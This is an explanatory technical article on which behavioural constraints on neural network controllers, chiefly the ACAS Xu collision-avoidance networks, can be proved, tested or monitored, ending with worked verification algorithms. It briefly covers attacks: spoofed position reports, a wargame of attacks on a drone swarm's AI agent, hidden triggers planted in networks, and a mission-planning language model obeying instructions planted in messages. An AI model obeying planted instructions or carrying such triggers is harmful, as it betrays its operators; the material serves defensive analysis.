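# Which behavioral constraints on neural network controllers can be verified, tested or only monitored

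## Neural network controllers and where constraints on them come from

A controller is the part of a system that reads measurements and chooses actions, and the plant is the physical system it acts on. For a collision-avoidance system, the plant is the aircraft and the traffic around it. A neural network controller chooses actions using a neural network, a mathematical function with thousands or millions of adjustable numbers that a computer has tuned on examples. Engineers often use one because a compact network can replace a set of rules too large to write down or store on board.

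A behavioral constraint is a statement of what the controller must or must not do under given conditions, for instance that it must order a turn when another aircraft is close ahead. These constraints have to be set before the system goes into service. Engineers usually get them from a hazard or security analysis, as sentences in ordinary language. A computer can prove that the network complies with some of them. Engineers can only test others in trials or monitor them in flight with an alarm, and nobody yet has a way to check the rest.

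### How a network turns measurements into an action

A neural network computes in layers. The first layer holds the inputs, numbers such as a distance or a speed. Each node in the next layer multiplies every number in the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through an activation function. A very common choice is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which leaves a positive sum unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. If u is the list of numbers in one layer, W the table of weights and b the list of biases, the next layer is v = ReLU(Wu + b). The last layer normally has no ReLU, and its values are the network's outputs.

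*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), a paper on proving facts about neural networks, uses a toy network with one input, two hidden nodes and one output. Each hidden node replaces negative values with 0. If the weights into the hidden nodes are 1 and −1, and the weights out of them are also 1 and −1, an input of 3 gives hidden values of 3 and 0 and an output of 3. An input of −2 gives hidden values of 0 and 2 and an output of 0 − 2 = −2. The output always equals the input, though neither hidden node shows this on its own. Anyone can work this out on paper for four weights, but nobody can do the same for thousands.

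During training, an optimization program adjusts the network's weights step by step until the outputs are close to the desired ones on a finite set of examples. Training guarantees nothing about the outputs for other inputs, and Katz and colleagues point out that networks can react wrongly even to slight changes in an input they otherwise handle well.

A neural network controls a plant through repeated passes in a loop. Sensors measure the plant, the network computes an action from the measurements, the action changes the plant, and the next measurements reflect that change. An action that looks harmless in one pass can do harm when the network reverses it a few seconds later.

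### An aircraft with three networks

An unmanned aircraft might carry three neural networks. In the air, a collision-avoidance network of the ACAS Xu type signals when to turn away from other traffic. On the ground, a second network uses camera images to estimate how far the aircraft has drifted from the taxiway centerline, and the steering corrects the drift. The third, a language model, plans the mission from the operator's instructions.

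The first of these has the longest research record. ACAS X is a family of collision-avoidance systems designed to succeed the one that all large commercial aircraft carry today, and ACAS Xu is the variant for unmanned aircraft. Its designers modeled encounters between two aircraft as a Markov decision process, in which each action has a known penalty and known probabilities of leading to each possible next situation. They solved the model in advance and stored the results in a lookup table, which holds a score for every possible advisory in each of millions of situations. In flight, the aircraft finds the nearest situation in the table and follows the advisory with the best score.

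*Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) starts from a table of scores that was too large for older aircraft computers, even after its makers had reduced it by a factor of 180. It still had 120 million grid points with five scores each, or 600 million numbers, and took up more than 2 gigabytes. Certifying new aircraft computers is slow and expensive, so the designers wanted something under about 120 megabytes that older hardware could hold. They trained a network to reproduce the scores, and it needed 2.4 megabytes.

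The network was also fifty times slower than the table. That matters because up to 30 intruders may be nearby, and each needs many evaluations in the one second between advisories. Julian and colleagues therefore split the table into 45 parts and trained a small network on each. Only one of these networks runs in any situation, which eliminated the slowdown.

The split uses two of the seven quantities that describe an encounter, the previous advisory and the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation. The previous advisory has five possible values, and Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, list nine for the time: 0, 1, 5, 10, 20, 50, 60, 80 and 100 seconds. There is one network for each combination, which makes 45 networks. For example, one network is used when the last advisory was "strong right" and the aircraft will lose vertical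 separation in five seconds. Its inputs are the five remaining quantities.

| Input | Meaning | Range |
|---|---|---|
| ρ | distance from own aircraft to intruder | 0 to 60,760 ft |
| θ | angle to intruder, relative to own heading | −π to π rad |
| ψ | heading of intruder, relative to own heading | −π to π rad |
| v_own | own speed | 100 to 1,200 ft/s |
| v_int | intruder's speed | 0 to 1,200 ft/s |

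The five outputs are scores for the five advisories: clear of conflict (no turn needed), weak left and weak right (1.5 degrees per second), and strong left and strong right (3 degrees per second). The public networks choose the advisory with the lowest score, whereas the 2018 design paper treats the highest score as best. Anyone writing a constraint on the scores has to know which convention applies. Each public network has six hidden layers of 50 ReLU nodes, 300 in all, and about 13,000 weights and biases.

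In 10 million simulated encounters, the first array of small networks that Julian and colleagues trained to copy the table had a near mid-air collision in 1.846 of every 10,000 encounters, compared with 1.472 for the table itself. After two changes to the training data, the networks' rate fell to 1.451, about the same as the table's, although they still reversed the direction of a turn somewhat more often.

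*Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) compared five of the public networks with the tables state by state. The networks agreed with the tables in 92 to 99 percent of states where the table gives "clear of conflict", but in only 57 to 70 percent of states where it orders a turn. Some of that gap may come from the choice of table. The tables in this comparison have about 90 million states for each previous advisory, far more than the one in the 2018 paper, and the networks probably never trained on them. Even so, average agreement can be high while agreement is weak in the states where the aircraft has to act.

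The 45 networks are not in service. Katz and colleagues call them an early prototype, and according to Boniol and colleagues the operational logic relies on certified lookup tables. But the prototype has become the most widely used reference in the research literature, so most of what is known about proving constraints on controllers comes from it.

### From losses to constraints

A list of constraints that an engineer writes without a systematic method will have gaps. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for deriving constraints from the harm that the system could do. It is based on the observation that accidents can happen even when no component has failed. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives the Mars Polar Lander as an example. When the spacecraft unfolded its legs, their sensors produced a false touchdown signal, as such sensors were known to do. The software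 followed its requirements for touchdown and shut off the engines 40 meters above the ground.

*Systems thinking for safety and security* (Young and Leveson, 2013) extended STPA to deliberate attacks under the name STPA-Sec. STPA-Sec starts with the system states that an attacker could exploit, regardless of who the attacker is, whereas security work often starts with a list of attackers and their techniques.

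The analysis starts with the losses that stakeholders consider unacceptable, such as the loss of a life, the aircraft, the mission or secret data. The next step is to identify hazards, which are states of the whole system that lead to a loss under worst-case external conditions. Two of the handbook's examples of hazards apply unchanged to the unmanned aircraft: aircraft violate minimum separation in flight, and an aircraft leaves its designated taxiway.

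Analysts then draw the control structure, a diagram of who commands what and which information flows back. For this aircraft, the operator at the top instructs the language-model planner, which sends a route to the flight controls. The collision-avoidance network can override that route with a turn. Position data about both aircraft flow back up. Leveson and Thomas give every controller a process model, its internal picture of the plant. The collision-avoidance network's process model consists of only the seven quantities that describe the encounter.

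With the diagram in hand, the analysts go through each control action and look for contexts in which it would cause a hazard. There are four ways for this to happen:

- the controller does not give the action when it is needed
- the controller gives the action when it should not
- the action comes too early, too late or in the wrong order
- the action stops too soon or goes on too long

For the collision-avoidance network, one entry under the second heading is that the network gives "clear of conflict" while an intruder is closing on a collision course. The handbook requires the second half of such a sentence to describe the true state of the world, not the controller's estimate of it.

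A loss scenario explains how the harmful action could come about. Analysts work backward from the action, through the network, to the data that feed it. At each point, STPA-Sec extends the ordinary safety analysis by asking whether an adversary could inject, falsify or block the information. Suppose someone transmits false position reports that put the intruder several miles off to one side. The distance ρ in the network's input is now much too large, and the angle θ is wrong. The network therefore outputs "clear of conflict", and the aircraft holds its course while the real intruder approaches. A retrained network would give the same advisory, because it is the right one for those inputs.

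The analysts invert the unsafe control action to get a constraint: *the collision-avoidance controller must not issue "clear of conflict" while an intruder is closing on a collision course.* They may derive further constraints from the scenario, such as one on how the aircraft must treat position reports it cannot confirm.

In *Operationalizing Wargaming for STPA-SEC of AI-Enabled Systems*, Walsh, Schulker and Cunningham (2026) of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute applied the method to a system much like this one. They ran a wargame about a drone swarm that guards a base. A single operator supervises the swarm through an AI agent, a computer-vision model reports what the cameras pick up, and a flight control system steers the drones. The defending team used STPA-Sec to anticipate attacks and choose countermeasures. The attacking team used a modified version of STPA-Sec,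 with incomplete knowledge of the design.

The two teams named the same four losses and almost the same hazards, although the defenders missed one, a drone that becomes uncontrollable. The attackers then devised 21 attacks. The defenders had not anticipated 11 of them, and 10 succeeded at least in part. Disguising intruders as friendly troops failed because the defenders had planned coded tags for their own people. Luring a drone off its route with ambiguous signals worked, and the defenders had no countermeasure. Practical trials would be needed to judge whether printed patches could hide a person from the vision model. One wargame is weak evidence of how often defenders miss attacks in general, but it shows that a careful analysis can leave out scenarios that matter, in which case nobody derives or checks the constraints those scenarios call for.

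*SAMD* (2026) uses STPA-Sec to find scenarios similar to the false position report, in which an attacker feeds false data to medical devices that contain machine learning.

### From a sentence to a check

The constraint on "clear of conflict" cannot yet be checked because it gives no numbers for "closing" or "collision course". The handbook's own sample constraints have "TBD" where a time or a speed belongs. In their analysis, Bak and Tran count a near mid-air collision when the aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally and have lost vertical separation.

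A second gap, harder to spot, is that the constraint refers to where the intruder is, while the network receives only where the intruder appears to be. One engineer might read the constraint as requiring the network to output a turn for every input that describes a close intruder on a collision course, while another might read it as a condition on the flight, even when position reports are false. A network can always meet the first requirement and the spoofing scenario would still be possible. Both engineers could therefore report that the aircraft satisfies the constraint but mean different things.

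In *Formal analysis of safety and security requirements of critical systems*, Howard, Butler and colleagues treat translation into a mathematical model as a separate step. One statement from their analysis of a greenhouse is that the seedling heater may not be activated when the temperature enters the critical range. Software can try to prove such statements only after they have been rewritten as conditions in a model of the system. This is possible when every term in the statement has a counterpart in the model. STPA-Sec does not guarantee this, and the engineer cannot tell from the analysis which kind of check a given statement allows.

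A constraint on a neural network controller can be checked by formal verification, testing or monitoring. It counts as verified only if there is a mathematical proof that it holds for every input in a stated set. Testing means running the controller on chosen or sampled cases and drawing a conclusion from the results. Monitoring means checking the controller's actual behavior against the constraint during operation.

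More testing does not amount to verification. Earlier certification work on collision avoidance ran 1.5 million simulated encounters, but Katz and colleagues object that no number of simulations can prove that a network with continuously varying inputs has no faults. Julian and colleagues, who built the networks and simulated millions of encounters themselves, make the same point.

A proof about the network alone doesn't help with the spoofed intruder, though, because the network's output is correct for the inputs it receives. Simulation would expose the problem only if the simulated encounters included false position reports, and the ordinary sensor noise in the 2018 simulations doesn't represent a deliberate attack. A monitor that compares the reported position with an independent measurement, such as radar, might catch the attack as it happens, if the aircraft carries a radar and the alarm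 leaves enough time to turn.

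## How to decide which kind of check a constraint allows

An engineer with a list of constraints from a hazard or security analysis has to match each one with a proof, a trial or an alarm. Four questions, asked in this order, settle most cases:

1. Can someone write a formula for the inputs that the constraint covers, and another for the outputs that it forbids?
2. Does the constraint concern a single decision, a whole flight, a comparison between decisions or flights, or how often something happens?
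3. Is there a model of the plant that engineers trust, or a distribution of situations that they can sample from?
4. Would a violation be visible in operation, and early enough to do something about it?

If both formulas exist and the constraint concerns a single decision, it is a candidate for a proof about the network alone. If it concerns a whole flight, the proof also needs a plant model. If the constraint specifies a frequency, it calls for testing, which needs a distribution to sample from. Without the formulas, plant model or distribution, an alarm may still work if the aircraft can detect a violation before it happens. A constraint that meets none of these conditions is an aspiration, meaning no available check can establish compliance with it as worded. Many constraints allow more than one check, and rewording a constraint often changes which checks are possible.

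### Formulas for inputs and outputs

Most tools that prove facts about networks expect the same form, which *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) gives as

for every input x: P(x) ⇒ Q(f(x))

An input-output property requires the output of a network f to satisfy a condition Q whenever its input satisfies a condition P. A verification tool either finds a counterexample, which is an input that satisfies P but whose output violates Q, or concludes that there is none. Engineers can write P and Q in a common language called VNN-LIB.

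Katz and colleagues wrote the constraint on "clear of conflict" in this way. Their P is:

- distance ρ between 1,500 and 1,800 feet
- angle to the intruder θ between −0.06 and 0.06 radians
- intruder's relative heading ψ at least 3.10 radians
- own speed at least 980 feet per second
- intruder's speed at least 960 feet per second

Q is the condition that "clear of conflict" does not have the lowest of the five scores. The formula defines "directly ahead" as within 3.4 degrees of the nose. It applies to 42 of the 45 networks. It excludes the three for encounters in which the last advisory was "clear of conflict" and the aircraft will stay vertically separated for at least another minute, presumably because no turn is needed yet.

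Nobody can write P for the taxiway camera, because its inputs are pixel values and "the picture shows the aircraft two meters left of the centerline" is not a formula about pixels. Seshia, Desai and colleagues, in *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks*, consider it very hard, if not impossible, to specify a task that imitates human perception. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes using a second trained network in place of the missing formula. P then becomes "the second network classifies the aircraft as left of the centerline". Regulators or certification bodies might supply such networks as references. The proof is only as reliable as the second network, which can also misclassify a picture.

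The formulas do not have to describe everything the network should do. *Deep Learning & Software Engineering* (2020) accepts that a learned model cannot be specified completely and recommends writing down conditions that any correct model must meet.

### Safety, liveness and hyperproperties

An execution is a sequence of states. For the aircraft, each state could hold both positions, both speeds and the current advisory, with one state per second. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) treats a property as the set of acceptable executions and defines two kinds of property.

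A safety property P rules out something bad. If an execution σ violates P, the violation is irreversible from some moment i, meaning that the first i states of σ followed by any continuation β still violate P. "The aircraft never comes within 500 feet of an intruder" is a safety property. So is "the network never reverses a turn within five seconds", even if a reversal would hurt no one, because the term refers only to the form of the constraint.

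A liveness property P requires that something good eventually happens. Formally, every finite beginning α has some continuation β such that α followed by β satisfies P. An example is "after avoiding an intruder, the aircraft eventually returns to its route". However long the aircraft has been off its route, it might still return, so no test flight or alarm can reveal a violation. Engineers can solve this by adding a deadline. "Returns within ten minutes" is a safety property, because once the deadline has passed without a return, the violation is final. However, someone has to justify the ten minutes, and a harmless return after eleven counts as a failure.

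Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, "the aircraft keeps turning until the intruder has passed" combines the safety property "it does not stop turning before the intruder has passed" with the liveness property "the intruder eventually passes". A monitor can detect a turn that stops too soon, but not an intruder that never passes. Proving safety involves showing that a condition holds at the start and that every step preserves it, while proving liveness usually involves showing that some quantity keeps shrinking and cannot shrink forever.

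Some constraints cannot be judged from a single execution. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) defines a hyperproperty as a set of sets of executions. A system satisfies it if the set of all its possible executions is one of those sets. Suppose the aircraft's radio traffic must not reveal a secret destination. To check this, one has to compare two flights that differ only in the destination and see whether a listener could tell them apart.

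Checking that a bounded sensor error does not change the advisory also requires comparing two decisions, one with the error and one without. If the engineer fixes the correct input x in advance, the advisory at x is known and only the decision with the error has to be checked, so the constraint is an input-output property, called local robustness. Katz and colleagues call a network δ-locally robust at x if it gives the same advisory for every x′ that differs from x by at most δ in each component. If the constraint must hold for every x, it is a hyperproperty.

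Clarkson and Schneider proved that a hyperproperty reduces to an ordinary safety property of k copies of the system running side by side if k partial executions are always enough to show a permanent violation. Katz and colleagues used the same idea with two copies of a network to check that inputs at most δ apart give scores at most ε apart. Seshia and colleagues infer that such comparisons are, in theory, not much harder to check than ordinary safety properties. In practice, the proof has to handle twice as many ReLU nodes and cover the whole input range, and in 2017 Katz and colleagues managed it only for small networks.

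Comparing scores instead of advisories was a sound choice. A network's scores vary continuously with its inputs, so at the boundary between "weak left" and "strong left", two inputs can be arbitrarily close together and still produce different advisories. The requirement "no small error ever changes the advisory" is therefore false for any network that gives more than one advisory. *Deep Learning & Software Engineering* raises the same objection to requiring a classifier to be robust everywhere.

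A proof that a design satisfies a hyperproperty may not carry over to an implementation that does only some of what the design allows, whereas a proof of an ordinary property always does. Clarkson and Schneider give the example of a program that may output 0, 1 or a secret bit. Its possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is, so it keeps the secret. An implementation that always outputs the secret bit does only what the program allows, but it reveals the secret. If a finite number of partial executions can refute a hyperproperty, as with the comparison between two sensor readings, the proof does carry over.

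Constraints on averages or frequencies across executions are hyperproperties too. "The mean response time in each execution is under one second" can be checked one execution at a time, but a limit on the mean over all executions cannot. Similarly, one collision does not violate a limit of one in 10,000 on the probability of collision. Even a long run of collisions does not prove a violation, because enough safe encounters could still bring the rate down, so trials can only show that a violation is more or less likely.

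### Models, distributions and warning time

*A Formalization of Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) divides a verification problem into a system, its environment and a specification. For an input-output property, the environment is a range of inputs. A closed-loop property is a condition on how controller and plant behave together over time, so its environment has to include how the aircraft responds to a turn and what the intruder may do. In *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer stress that proofs about the network alone cannot show that the controlled system is safe, because they leave out the physics. They also object that many closed-loop proofs cover only a few seconds, whereas a car's cruise control has to be safe on a trip of any length.

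Testing requires a distribution of situations to sample from, rather than a plant model that supports proof. Engineers can estimate a rough distribution for ordinary air traffic by observing how aircraft encounter each other, but they can't do this for attacks, because an attacker deliberately chooses a situation in which the attack works.

Monitoring requires something to observe. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, warn that not every proved property can be monitored, because it may depend on a physical state that no sensor measures, on the future, or on a calculation that takes too long. A separation of less than 500 feet is easy to detect, but an alarm at that point comes too late to prevent harm. The monitor has to track the predicted separation instead, and the threshold at which it acts often has to be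 set through trials.

### Seven constraints for the aircraft

| Constraint | What it concerns | Check | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. No "clear of conflict" for a near, head-on intruder | a single decision | proof about the network alone | Ranges on five inputs describe the situation, and a comparison of scores describes the forbidden output. |
| 2. A bounded sensor error does not change the advisory | a comparison of two decisions | proof around chosen inputs | With one input fixed, only the other decision is open. For all inputs at once, the constraint is false. |
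| 3. The aircraft never comes within 500 feet of an intruder | a whole flight | proof with a plant model; monitoring of predicted distance | The outcome depends on how both aircraft move. |
| 4. The probability of collision per encounter stays below a target | a frequency | testing | Engineers can sample encounters, but no single encounter decides the matter. |
| 5. The network is not used outside its operating domain | the conditions of use | monitoring | The constraint limits the surroundings, which change during the flight. |
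| 6. The network holds no hidden trigger | all inputs, with an unknown pattern | none as worded; proof can exclude some triggers | Nobody can write a formula for a pattern that only the attacker knows. |
| 7. The mission planner never obeys instructions planted in messages it reads | a comparison of two plans | none as worded; testing against known attacks and monitoring of actions help | No formula separates a planted instruction from useful information. |

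The operating domain in constraint 5 is the stated range of conditions the controller is meant for. The check is easy when the domain is a range of speeds, but much harder when it is "traffic like that in the training data", because no single measurement is enough to detect a departure from it.

A hidden trigger is an input pattern that someone planted during training. The network behaves normally until the pattern appears, then does what the attacker wants. Ordinary tests miss the trigger unless they contain the pattern. A proof of constraint 1 covers every input in the stated range, so no trigger in that range can produce "clear of conflict". A trigger outside that range, or one with a different effect, remains possible.

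Testing constraint 7 requires someone to decide which sentences count as instructions. One could delete the planted instruction and see whether the plan changes, but some messages should change the plan, such as one saying that an airfield has closed. Zheng and colleagues note that many open-ended tasks are difficult even to specify.

### Rewording "robust to spoofing"

An analysis of false position reports could easily produce the requirement "the controller shall be robust to spoofing". It specifies no inputs, forbidden output or period of time, so it is an aspiration. Zheng and colleagues make a similar point about "maintain a safe distance", which is precise only once engineers specify the context and assumptions.

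The constraint could be reworded as "For each encounter on this list, an error of up to 500 feet in the reported position does not change the advisory." This is local robustness, and a tool can try to prove it by analyzing the network alone. But the rewording leaves out most of the threat. The attacker in the loss scenario shifted the intruder's reported position by several miles, and the new constraint does not cover encounters that are not on the list.

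Another version reads: "If reported positions are wrong by up to 500 feet throughout the flight, the aircraft never comes within 500 feet of the intruder." This is closer to what the analysts cared about, because it allows the advisory to change as long as the flight stays safe. It requires a plant model and still assumes a limit on what the attacker can do.

A test could include errors of any size. For example, it could check that the collision rate in simulated encounters with false reports stays below the target. The test's designer then has to choose how often each kind of false report occurs. The collision rate can be well below the target even if one rare report causes a collision every time, and an attacker would look for that report.

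For a monitor, the constraint might become: "If radar and the reported position differ by more than 500 feet for two seconds, the aircraft stops relying on the report and alerts the operator." This catches large errors whatever their cause, but it misses smaller ones and doesn't describe the network's behavior.

The alarm and the closed-loop proof can each cover cases the other misses, but only if the proof allows for any error that can occur without the alarm sounding. If the radar can be off by 100 feet, a report can be 600 feet from the truth without setting off the alarm, so the proof has to allow for 600 feet. It also has to allow for a much larger error during the two seconds before the alarm sounds.

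All of these versions are legitimate, but an engineer who proves the version about listed encounters and then records "robust to spoofing: verified" has made a false claim. The original sentence should stay on file with each rewording, along with a note of what the rewording dropped. Zheng and colleagues likewise want every requirement to be traceable from its ordinary-language source to the tests, proofs and monitors that cover it. They expect language models to help draft the formulas, but warn that a well-formed formula can still misstate the requirement or leave out an exception.

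### Whether the provable constraint is the one that matters

Seshia and colleagues collected the kinds of specification that researchers had written for neural networks. Besides robustness and input-output conditions, they list:

- semantic invariance: changes that do not matter leave the output alone, so the taxiway network's estimate should not depend on the time of day
- monotonicity: if one loan applicant earns more than another and is otherwise identical, the network does not reject the first and accept the second
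- distributional assumptions: the inputs in use come from the same distribution as the training data
- temporal specifications: conditions on sequences of states, for networks that have a memory
- system-level specifications: conditions on the whole system, such as a minimum distance between a moving car and any obstacle

They consider the system-level kind the easiest to state precisely, at least for engineered systems, and they doubt that robustness is enough by itself. A robustness condition treats all wrong outputs alike, even though some have no effect on the system and others are disastrous. Coverage is also a problem. *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (2024) points out that the small neighborhoods in most robustness proofs may not contain a single input from the test data.

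The formula for constraint 1 shows that a provable constraint can have little to do with the hazard that motivated it. At the speeds it requires, about 670 miles per hour for the unmanned aircraft, the two aircraft close at more than 1,900 feet per second. Starting 1,800 feet apart, they are within 500 feet of each other in about 0.7 seconds, before the next advisory is due. A turn of three degrees per second moves the unmanned aircraft only about 20 feet sideways before the two meet. The turn comes too late if they have already lost vertical separation, and if they will lose it in five seconds, they will have passed each other by then. The formula excludes slower aircraft, which have time to turn. The proof is still useful, because a network that failed here would be badly wrong, but it does little to show that the aircraft avoids collisions.

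A formula can also forbid harmless behavior. Katz and colleagues required that "clear of conflict" never get the worst score when the intruder is far away and much slower. They found counterexamples in 35 of the 36 networks they checked, and later judged the behavior acceptable because the networks are strongly biased toward repeating the previous advisory. That explanation is plausible, but it came after the result, and a team won't find any faults if it drops every constraint that a network fails.

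One remedy is to tie the network's constraint to what its inputs mean. Seshia and colleagues propose a semantic form of robustness, in which if two similar scenes s and s′ are rendered as pictures x and x′, then f(x) and f(x′) must also be similar. For the taxiway camera, a scene could be the aircraft's offset, its heading and the light. This moves the difficulty to the rendering, which has to produce the pictures a real camera would take, and Seshia and colleagues describe work on it as very preliminary.

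Teuber and colleagues derive the network's constraint from the system-level one. They start with a control envelope, a rule specifying which actions are permitted in each state, and a proof that any controller following the rule keeps the system safe indefinitely. The network must then choose a permitted action in every state that the proof covers. This is an input-output property, and proving it also proves the closed-loop property, provided that the plant model is right. However, the resulting formulas often multiply inputs together, and standard network verification tools accept only linear conditions.

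## Proving input-output constraints on the network alone

In 2017, proving a single constraint on one collision-avoidance network could take more than two days. In 2026, the best programs settled each of the standard constraints within two minutes. Both the old and new methods describe a violation as a list of equations and inequalities, then show that no input satisfies all of them.

### Turning a constraint into a query

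A verifier, the program that attempts the proof, turns an input-output constraint, P(x) ⇒ Q(f(x)), into a search for violations. Its query has three parts:

- the input condition P, usually a lowest and a highest value for each input, which together form a box
- the equations of the network
- the opposite of the output condition Q

If no input satisfies all three parts, the query is unsatisfiable and the constraint is proved. If some input does, the query is satisfiable and that input is a counterexample to the constraint. The terms are easy to misread because "unsatisfiable" is the good result.

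Katz and colleagues represent each ReLU node by two variables, its value before the ReLU and its value after. An ACAS Xu network has 300 such nodes, five inputs and five outputs, so a query about it has 610 variables. These must satisfy 305 linear equations and 300 conditions of the form after = max(0, before). Without those 300 conditions, software that has existed for decades could solve the query routinely.

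The same paper defines ten properties of the ACAS Xu networks, which have since become a standard test for verifiers. Property 1 concerns an intruder that is far away and much slower than the unmanned aircraft:

ρ ≥ 55,947.691, v_own ≥ 1,145, v_int ≤ 60 ⇒ the score of "clear of conflict" is at most 1,500

Property 5 concerns a nearby intruder that approaches from the left:

250 ≤ ρ ≤ 400, 0.2 ≤ θ ≤ 0.4, −π ≤ ψ ≤ −π + 0.005, 100 ≤ v_own ≤ 400, 0 ≤ v_int ≤ 400 ⇒ "strong right" has the lowest score

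Distances are in feet, angles in radians and speeds in feet per second. Property 1's output condition is violated when a single inequality holds, score > 1,500. Property 5 takes more work to check, because the network violates it if any of the other four advisories has a lower score than "strong right". The verifier can run a separate query for each of those four advisories, and the property holds if all four queries are unsatisfiable.

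Local robustness fits the same form. For a chosen input x and a tolerance δ, the engineer runs the network at x to get the advisory. The query is then whether there is an x′, with |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ δ for each component i, at which another advisory has a lower score than the original one.

The tolerance can be set separately for each input, and it should be when it represents a real sensor error. Suppose the intruder is 5,000 feet away and its reported position may be wrong by up to 500 feet in any direction. The reported distance then lies between 4,500 and 5,500 feet, and the reported angle is off by at most arcsin(500/5,000), just over 0.1 radians. A proof for the box with these ranges covers every such error. The corners of the box also contain some errors larger than 500 feet, so if the verifier returns a counterexample, the engineer has to check that its position error is at most 500 feet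 before calling it a fault.

### A proof by hand

A network with one input and two hidden nodes is enough to show how the proofs work. Let x lie between −1 and 1, and let the output be

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

The constraint is y ≤ 1.5, so the query asks for an x in the range that gives y > 1.5.

The simplest method is interval arithmetic, which computes a lower and upper bound for each node in turn. Since x and −x both lie between −1 and 1, each ReLU lies between 0 and 1, so their sum, y, lies between 0 and 2. This range is too wide to prove the constraint. It is an over-approximation, which means it contains every value y can take but also some that y never takes. The extra values appear because interval arithmetic bounds each ReLU separately, without accounting for the fact that both depend on the same x and cannot both be 1.

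Splitting the range of x at 0 proves that y ≤ 1.5. If x is between 0 and 1, ReLU(−x) is 0 and y is at most 1. If x is between −1 and 0, ReLU(x) is 0 and y is also at most 1. The two halves cover the whole range, so y ≤ 1 everywhere.

The constraint y ≤ 0.9 is false because the output is 1 at x = 1, so no amount of splitting would prove it. Running the network once at x = 1 confirms this counterexample. The first interval calculation gave an upper bound of 2 on the output, which is too loose to show which of the two constraints is true.

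A verifier is sound if it never reports a proof of a constraint that the network violates. It is complete if, given enough time, it always returns a proof or a counterexample. Interval arithmetic without splitting is sound but incomplete, since it often returns "unknown".

### Reluplex: break a ReLU, then repair it

The 2017 method extends simplex, a standard procedure for finding numbers that satisfy a list of linear equations and inequalities. Simplex starts with provisional values, some of them outside their permitted ranges, and corrects one variable at a time. If a variable is out of range and changing the others within their ranges cannot bring it back, the list has no solution.

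Simplex cannot handle a ReLU directly because the function bends at zero. Each ReLU can be split into two linear cases, active (the value passes through unchanged) and inactive (the value becomes zero), but 300 ReLU nodes have 2³⁰⁰ combinations of cases, too many to check one by one.

Reluplex postpones the choice. It lets the provisional values violate a ReLU, just as simplex lets them violate a range, and repairs the violation later. Katz and colleagues use the equations of the hand example to check whether any x between 0 and 1 gives a y between 0.5 and 1. If a and b are the values before the two ReLUs, and A and B are the values after them, then a = x, b = −x and y = A + B.

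1. Every variable starts at 0. This is too low for y, so y goes up to 0.5.
2. Now y = A + B fails, so A goes up to 0.5.
3. Now A = ReLU(a) fails, because a is still 0. The repair raises a to 0.5.
4. Now a = x fails, so x goes up to 0.5.
5. Now b = −x fails, so b goes down to −0.5. ReLU(b) is 0, which matches B.

Every condition holds, and x = 0.5 is a solution. Reluplex never had to decide in advance which ReLUs were active.

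Repairs can also cycle without reaching a solution. When Reluplex has repaired the same ReLU five times, it splits that node into its two cases and searches each one separately. For the query y > 1.5 with x between −1 and 1, no repair can succeed. If x ≥ 0, then B = 0 and y = x, which is at most 1. If x ≤ 0, then A = 0 and y = −x, which is also at most 1. Neither case has a solution, so the constraint is proved.

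During the search, Reluplex also narrows the range of each variable. Once the range of a ReLU's input lies entirely on one side of zero, only one case remains, so Reluplex does not need to split on that ReLU. On the ACAS Xu networks, Katz and colleagues found that splitting on about a tenth of the ReLUs was often enough to settle the rest.

### Bounding the output with straight lines

Most of today's leading verifiers start with bounds instead of simplex. CROWN, a widely used method of this type, avoids some of the loss in interval arithmetic by keeping track of how each node depends on the inputs. It encloses each ReLU between two straight lines. If the value z before the ReLU lies between l and u, with l below zero and u above it, then

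αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), for any α between 0 and 1

The upper line joins the two ends of the graph, and the lower line passes through the bend. If l and u are on the same side of zero, the ReLU is a straight line between them and needs no approximation.

In the hand example, l is −1 and u is 1 for both nodes. The upper lines are (x + 1)/2 for ReLU(x) and (−x + 1)/2 for ReLU(−x). Adding them cancels x and gives y ≤ 1. This proves the constraint without the split that intervals needed.

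For a network with several layers, the calculation runs backward from the output:

1. Find l and u for every hidden node, starting with the layer nearest the inputs.
2. Write the quantity of interest, such as the difference between two scores, as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer.
3. To get an upper bound, replace each ReLU with its upper line if its weight is positive and with its lower line if its weight is negative.
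4. Repeat this layer by layer until only the inputs remain.
5. Take the largest value of the resulting linear formula over the input box, which always lies at a corner.

All of this is multiplication and addition of large tables of numbers, work that graphics processors do very quickly.

The lines can still be too loose. Take z = ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.5) for x between −1 and 1. The true maximum is 0.5, at x = 0.5. The first ReLU has a positive weight, so its upper line (x + 1)/2 applies. The second has a negative weight, so its lower line α(x − 0.5) applies. The upper bound is therefore

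(x + 1)/2 − 2α(x − 0.5)

which equals 3α at x = −1 and 1 − α at x = 1. With α = 0 the bound on z is 1, and with α = 1 it is 3. The best choice is α = 0.25, which gives 0.75. Searching for good values of α in this way is the idea behind α-CROWN, a refinement of CROWN. But even the best α leaves the bound at 0.75, so the method cannot prove the true constraint z ≤ 0.6.

### Branch and bound

As in the hand example, the remedy is to split the problem and bound each part. On the range from −1 to 0, both ReLUs are inactive and z is 0. On the range from 0 to 1, the first ReLU equals x, and the upper bound becomes x − 2α(x − 0.5). With α = 0.5, this is 0.5 for every x. One split therefore lowers the bound from 0.75 to 0.5, which proves z ≤ 0.6.

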